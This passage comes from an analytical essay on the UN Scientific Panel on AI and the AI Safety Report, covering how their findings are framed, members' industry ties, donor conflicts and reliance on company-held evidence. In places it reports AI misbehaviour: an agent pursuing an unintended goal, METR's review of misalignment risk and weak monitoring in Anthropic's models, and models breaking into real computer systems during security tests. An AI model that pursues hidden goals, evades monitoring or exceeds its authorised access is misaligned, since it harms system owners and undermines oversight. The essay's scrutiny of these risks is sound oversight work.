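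He also treats harmful behavior as something developers engineered, which is only partly right. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that stayed in the same place throughout training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody intended this, but people designed the training that caused it. A developer can be responsible for behavior it didn't intend, just as a car maker is responsible for faulty brakes.

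His strongest point is about the definition, because other institutions may quote it without the rest of the report. The Panel could fix it by adding that people design AI systems, choose their training data and set their objectives. This addition would make the definition more accurate without recommending any policy.

McNeil argues more broadly that deciding what counts as an opportunity is already political. He thinks the Panel treats countries' exclusion from the AI economy as the problem and assumes that wider adoption is the solution. He also faults it for not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power and data. The Panel's mandate doesn't allow such recommendations, but it could describe what the reforms might achieve.

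### Guterres and the co-chairs

Many people first heard about the report from officials. At the launch on 1 July 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres drew "a single lesson" from it: without shared rules, governments and people will have less say as AI advances. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he then told governments, "Do not wait." He left before the co-chairs spoke, out of respect for the Panel's independence.

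The Panel had not written "do not wait", though its version of the evidence dilemma leans towards that advice. Guterres was entitled to give political advice, but the setting made it easy to mistake his conclusion for the scientists'. UN News' *'The science is here'* put his advice near the top, above the findings. It also reported Ressa's statement that the risks to societies, security and the human species were already "too high", which is another value judgement because it depends on how much risk people should accept.

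At the press conference, journalists repeatedly asked the co-chairs for recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to check new models before release. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Bengio and Ressa declined to make any recommendations each time. Bengio argued that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and he cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep them apart.

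The co-chairs found this separation hard to maintain when they spoke freely. When asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent testing, AI safety institutes and incident reporting as ways to make AI more transparent, and all three appear in the report. She called the passage on regulating systems instead of content the report's "strongest directional claim", a phrase that fairly describes a recommendation. She handled the problem well at another point, when she told reporters she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before encouraging them to inform citizens.

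Bengio also told reporters that he and Ressa take part in policy debates outside the Panel because scientists' voices matter there. Few people would want experts to give up that right, and a rule against advocacy might drive good scientists away. But Salvaggio interprets the Panel's definition of AI partly in light of Bengio's campaigning on extinction risk. For readers like him, a chair's advocacy can affect the credibility of text that 39 other people approved.

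Some evidence suggests that the general public is more forgiving. Kotcher, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?*, showed Americans statements by a fictional climate scientist. His credibility suffered only when he advocated building more nuclear power plants. The experiment didn't test statements by the chair of an international assessment, whom governments may judge more strictly. The AI assessments could ask their chairs to say when they are speaking for themselves and to leave policy advice out of launch events.

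### Three remedies compared

*The Honest Broker* (Pielke, 2007) distinguishes experts who argue for one policy from "honest brokers", who widen or clarify the range of choices. Pielke doesn't object to open advocacy, but he is more worried about "stealth" advocacy, in which experts promote a policy while claiming only to report the science. The sentence about the Global Fund is a minor case of this. An honest broker would have listed the fund beside other ways to help countries with little computing power. The Panel mentions several separately, including open-weight models and cheaper access to companies' systems.

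Pielke thinks a varied committee can set out policy options better than one person can, which suits a panel of 40. But somebody still has to decide which options are serious enough to include, and a long list doesn't help a minister who can't tell what each option would do.

*Cartography of Pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) develops Edenhofer's comparison of scientists to mapmakers. Each pathway on the map combines a goal, the means of reaching it and the side effects. Edenhofer and Kowarsch argue that goals and means can't be fully separated, because people may change a goal once they see what it requires. For instance, a government might want strict limits on warming but reconsider on learning that meeting them would take farmland for energy crops. Scientists would therefore work out the pathways with the people affected, and revise them as everyone learned more.

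Mapping AI policies and their likely effects is the most thorough way to handle disputes about values, but AI researchers aren't ready to do it. Climate economists have models that link policies to emissions and costs, although the results are uncertain. Nothing comparable exists for AI. The OECD scenarios in the Safety Report describe how fast AI might advance by 2030, not what different policies would achieve. A map of AI policies would currently contain a lot of guesswork, and the UN Panel would struggle to produce one every year.

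If-then statements are the easiest remedy to adopt because authors can use them one sentence at a time. As in fisheries advice, they say that if governments want a certain outcome, then a certain consequence follows. They differ from AI companies' if-then commitments, in which the "if" is a model's capability and the company has already chosen both the limit and the response. The main weakness of if-then statements is that an author can hide a recommendation behind a goal that nobody would reject, such as avoiding catastrophe. A useful condition names a goal that some governments might reasonably rank below another.

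The AI assessments could use if-then statements throughout and add a list of options wherever a policy is in dispute. Pathway maps would be worth trying on one narrow question where researchers can estimate the effects, such as how to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

### One sentence rewritten

The Safety Report's sentence on open-weight models shows what the change would involve. In full, it tells developers not to release such models without the tests used for closed models and some additional ones, because malicious users can retrain a model and remove its protections. The same section contains enough evidence for a conditional version:

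If governments want to stop people from using open-weight models to make biological weapons, developers would need to test capable models before release, because nobody can recall them afterwards. They would also have to test versions retrained to remove the safeguards. Removing dangerous material from the training data withstands such retraining better than adding safeguards later, but it may also weaken useful abilities. If governments care more about giving researchers in poorer countries access to AI, they could exempt models below an agreed level of capability, though some dangerous models might then escape testing.

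The new version replaces "catastrophic harm" with a specific harm and gives a drawback of each choice. A government that rejects the first goal can still use the facts. However, the new version is more than twice as long, and "capable" would need a definition. It also covers only two goals, and a ministry trying to build up its own AI industry would want a third.

Officials and journalists will probably shorten the passage when they quote it. The authors can make shortened quotations less misleading by stating each goal in the same sentence as the advice that depends on it, so that anyone who leaves out the goal has to cut the sentence.

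## Company ties, donors and evidence held by AI developers

Even if an assessment's advice is carefully worded, readers may ask who employs its authors, who paid for it and where its evidence came from. Guston's model of a boundary organization has two sides, science and government. In AI, companies form a third side because they employ many of the leading scientists and hold much of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025.

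Companies also took part in earlier assessments. Car makers helped fund the Health Effects Institute, and industry engineers sit on the ozone technology panel. Outsiders could test a car's exhaust or measure CFCs in the air. They can also test a released AI model, but they can't see how its developer trained it, what the developer's own tests found or how criminals have used it.

### Who works for AI companies

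According to Oweke, four of the UN Panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. He doesn't name them, but four people on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page fit the description. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads research at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. The page lists nobody with a post at OpenAI or Anthropic.

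At least seven other members have founded or work for companies that develop or use AI. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also builds language models. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory.

Four people can't control a panel of 40, especially when no member has a veto, but they could have more influence in the working groups. If the members were spread evenly over the seven groups, each group would have about six people, perhaps only one of whom has worked on a very large model. The others would have good reason to defer to that person on technical points.

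The members have promised not to accept instructions from anyone, but their employers still decide their promotions and pay. Oweke notes that some of the American companies have been accused of suppressing employees' unfavorable research. A company researcher worried about this might leave out a damaging finding without being instructed to.

None of the Safety Report's writers lists a job at a leading AI developer. Most of those listed in the 2026 edition (Bengio and colleagues) work at universities, think tanks or research organizations, and two describe themselves as independent. The report's writers are more clearly separated from AI developers than the UN Panel's members are. But a list of employers doesn't show grants, consultancies, shares or past jobs, any of which could matter as much as a current post.

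Companies become involved later, when they review the draft. The 2026 edition lists 18 company reviewers, from the leading AI developers to small firms such as Digital Umuganda in Rwanda. Thirty organizations reviewed the draft as civil society groups, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. At least five of the 30 also employed one of the report's writers, so they were partly reviewing their own colleagues' work. About 70 individuals also reviewed the draft informally, and the report lists their names but not their employers.

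The writers could reject any comment from a company, but a company could still influence the report by supplying a convincing correction that nobody outside the company could check. Publishing the companies' comments with the writers' replies would let readers see whether this happened.

### The UN Panel's donors

The UN Panel's July report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions", without which the Panel could not have done its work. Tucker and colleagues object that the report gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from other help. For example, the Panel held its only in-person working meeting in Madrid, but the donor list doesn't show whether hosting it was Spain's contribution.

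The Omidyar Network is the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. In April 2024, it announced that it had bought shares in the AI developer Anthropic alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations (Omidyar Network, 2024). The shares came from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. It is unclear from the announcement whether the figure of just under 50,000 shares refers to Omidyar's own holding or the total. According to ImpactAlpha, which covers philanthropic investing, the three organizations together spent $7.5 million.

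The foundations had a public purpose. Omidyar Network hoped that even a small stake held by "mission-aligned investors" would help protect Anthropic's emphasis on safety. A donor with that aim might want the UN Panel to take AI risks seriously, and would also profit if Anthropic did well. The donor list mentions neither the aim nor the financial interest. They don't show that the donor influenced the report, but readers needed to know about both to judge whether it might have.

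*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news outlet Byline Times, alleges that the UN Panel has "close ties" to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. Its headline names OpenAI and Anthropic and reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts". That word could mean anything from a member's routine, properly declared interest to a scandal in which an interest biased a finding.

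It is established that Omidyar bought Anthropic shares, but the claim that donors' ties compromised the UN Panel is an allegation. If the claim about Anthropic is based on that purchase, "financed" is too strong, because the money went to FTX's creditors, not to Anthropic.

The UN Panel's work shows little sign of protecting the industry. Its September brief on the OpenAI incident blamed neglected security practices and current training methods, and the Panel suggested that AI safety may now be a matter of countries' collective security and not only of how companies are run. The criticism of training methods also applies to Anthropic, even if an investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of a competitor. Salvaggio thinks companies benefit more subtly from a definition of AI that leaves out the people who build it. Computer scientists often describe AI this way, so the definition need not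 have been influenced by money.

Tucker and colleagues published their criticism in Tech Policy Press, which has also received money from the Omidyar Network and disclosed this below the article. So at least one recipient of the network's money was free to publish criticism of another, and readers could take the connection into account.

### Evidence that only developers have

The UN Panel says it depends on companies, which largely design the methods for testing their own models. Government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. The Panel writes that without independent testing like that of medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

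Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel then relies on much the same evidence. For example, the Panel reports that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed internal risk thresholds, citing mainly policies and announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These documents can't show whether a company applied its threshold correctly, and the Panel notes that nobody outside the companies verifies this.

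The criticism is less fair to the Panel's estimate of how fast AI agents are improving. That estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, not from a developer. Tucker and colleagues call such evidence "developer-adjacent", which is reasonable if they mean that testers depend on companies for early access. But a test that other researchers can repeat on a released model deserves more trust than a figure that only the company can produce.

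The Safety Report shows officials more clearly than the UN Panel's executive summary where the evidence on AI use in cyberattacks comes from. It cites "security analyses by AI companies" as indicating that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks, while the UN Panel's summary states only that criminals "have been documented" doing so.

Company evidence can be wrong in either direction. A developer that fears regulation may play down a danger, while one that wants customers or investors may exaggerate what its model can do. Assessments could list the sources of their evidence in a table like this one, which uses claims from the two reports.

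| Claim | Who produced the evidence | What outsiders can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers use AI tools in cyberattacks | AI companies' security teams | Little, because only the companies see their users' activity |
| Tests of some 2025 models could not rule out help with biological weapons | The developers | Some of it, by testing the released models, but not the developers' internal results |
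| Developers hold back models above a risk threshold | The developers' policies and announcements | That the policies exist, but not how well the companies follow them |
| The tasks AI agents can handle double in length every four to seven months | METR | Most of it, by running similar tests on released models |

### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on its models and removed some material from the public version. More than 60 pages of the report cover misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that section for METR using Anthropic's internal version.

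They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They did not think they could confidently rule out misalignment from Anthropic's evidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld, they also thought its monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A scientist who read only the public version, or an international panel that summarizes published research, could therefore have judged the monitoring too favorably.

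The withheld examples didn't reverse METR's overall conclusion, so the public version wasn't entirely misleading. In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report and did not examine its data. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. Still, readers of future reviews under such terms would have to wonder whether a company had blocked a harsher one.

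The terms were better for a second review in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether they mattered. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. International assessments could cite reviews like this one and state the terms under which the reviewers worked.

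Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an external pilot study of the risks from agents used inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a short statement that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions.

Outside scrutiny can also reveal things that a company doesn't know about itself. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR, and which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others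 as serious. An assessment that had quoted the July disclosure would have undercounted the incidents, although Anthropic had hidden nothing.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company to hold it to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and adds that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

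METR's ties to the industry are a strong argument against treating it as a regulator, but a weaker one against using its reviews as evidence. It has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Still, assessors who rely on METR should mention these ties and look for reviews by government institutes or groups with fewer connections to the industry.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape control. If so, reviewers given more access would still lack an agreed way to judge what they read. She wants the evidence itself to be public, so that safety standards don't depend on the private judgement of a few experts.

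A trusted reviewer is the best option for evidence that can't be public, such as details of an unfixed security flaw. For most other evidence, Cotra's proposal would help international assessments more, because scientists in every country could examine the data. Companies would probably also hesitate to give confidential material to a UN Panel with members of 37 nationalities.

### How other bodies handle interests

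The UN Panel writes its own rules on conflicts of interest, so some people with company ties are helping to draft the rules that should cover those ties. The table is based on Tucker and colleagues' account of the medicines, health and climate bodies.

| Body | What experts disclose | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Medicines Agency | Each member's interests, on a form | Anyone, in a searchable database |
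| World Health Organization | Members' interests, ahead of meetings and reports | Readers of the disclosures for that meeting or report |
| IPCC | Each expert's interests | A standing committee, in confidence |
| Ozone technology panel | Each member's interests, every year | Anyone |
| UN Panel | Financial, professional and personal interests | The Panel's public account doesn't specify |
| Safety Report | Employers, in the 2026 edition | Anyone |

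Under confidential review, experts may be more willing to report a spouse's job or the size of a shareholding, and a committee can ask follow-up questions. But outsiders have to trust the committee. The climate panel can ask for that trust more easily because it has been working for decades, while the UN Panel is less than a year old.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI already requires its members to disclose their interests, so publishing the declarations would take little extra work. To protect members' privacy, the Panel could name the companies in which they hold shares without giving amounts, and leave out home addresses and relatives' names. Tucker and colleagues also favor publishing each member's declaration, because the Panel itself warns about the concentration of AI power.

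### The cost of excluding industry experts

A ban on industry ties would be the simplest protection, but it would deprive the UN Panel of technical knowledge and could make it less legitimate to developing countries. Depending on how strict it was, a ban could have excluded up to 11 of the 40 members, including three of the eight from African countries. Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft in Kenya, Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde runs a company called CoastGIS, and Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Lelapa AI. In countries with few AI laboratories, the people who know the technology best may have to work for a foreign company or start their own.

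Company researchers know which safeguards work outside a laboratory, how much they cost and how developers get around a badly written test. But their most useful knowledge is often confidential. Suppose a member knows from unpublished work that a sentence in the draft is wrong. The member can stay silent, or object without being able to explain why. The ozone technology panel excludes anyone in this position from the discussion. The same rule for AI might keep company researchers from discussing the subjects they know best.

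The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers a compromise in which the experts who write the main report would have no direct ties to industry or government. Companies and civil society would advise through separate councils, and each working group could include up to three experts with industry ties.

This is better than either a full ban or open membership because it keeps company knowledge in the working groups and leaves the final text to people without direct ties. However, the limit of three should depend on the size of the group, because three people would be half of a group of six but 15% of a group of 20.

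The Safety Report comes close to this compromise, with independent writers and company reviewers. The UN Panel can't easily copy this arrangement before its members' terms end in 2029, but it could already keep company employees out of the small editorial group that makes urgent decisions about the text.

### Testing the proposed remedies

Two of the five reforms Tucker and colleagues propose deal directly with company ties and money. Under the first, the UN Panel would publish declarations of interest and full details of its funding, and create a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion or decision. Under the second, governments and the UN would pool donations so that no donor's money went to a particular output, and separate the scientific work more firmly from the secretariat. Tucker and colleagues think governments and the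 UN Secretariat would have to carry out both.

Publishing the amounts and conditions of each donation is the easiest step. If the UN Panel had published them in July, with a sentence on Omidyar's Anthropic shares, later reports about its donors would have revealed less. Disclosure would have shown that the Panel had nothing to hide, though it wouldn't have removed the donor's financial interest.

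The September brief is a good test of a recusal rule. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, and Google competes with it, so both companies had a stake in the UN Panel's conclusions about the incident. Nothing suggests that a member from either company acted improperly, but a committee should have decided in advance whether those members could take part. They could have answered factual questions about how companies contain AI agents, then withdrawn while the others wrote and approved the findings. Even if all 11 members with company ties had withdrawn, 29 would have remained.

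Members of the ozone technology panel judge their colleagues' conflicts of interest. AI risk assessments should not copy this practice, because a committee of three outsiders, such as a judge and two scientists from other fields, could decide more fairly and would cost little.

Pooled funding would stop a government from paying for a brief on its favorite subject, but it wouldn't remove the financial interest of a donor who owns shares in an AI company. Refusing donations from everyone who holds such shares might exclude most large foundations and pension funds, since so many own shares in technology companies. It would be more practical for the UN to refuse money from AI developers and from donors with large direct stakes in them, and to require donors to disclose smaller holdings publicly.

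The UN Panel's separation from its secretariat should cover fundraising. Two secretariat staff from the UN's digital office handle the Panel's fundraising and logistics. Fundraisers have a reason to want findings that donors like. These staff don't need to see drafts, so the Panel could withhold the report from them until it is published.

None of the five reforms would reduce the AI assessments' dependence on company evidence, although Tucker and colleagues raise the problem. Governments can do more to reduce it than scientists, because they can require developers to share information. EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and similar laws elsewhere would give the assessments data that companies had not selected. Until then, authors could state beside each important finding whether its evidence came from a company alone, from a company with an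 outside check, or from independent researchers.
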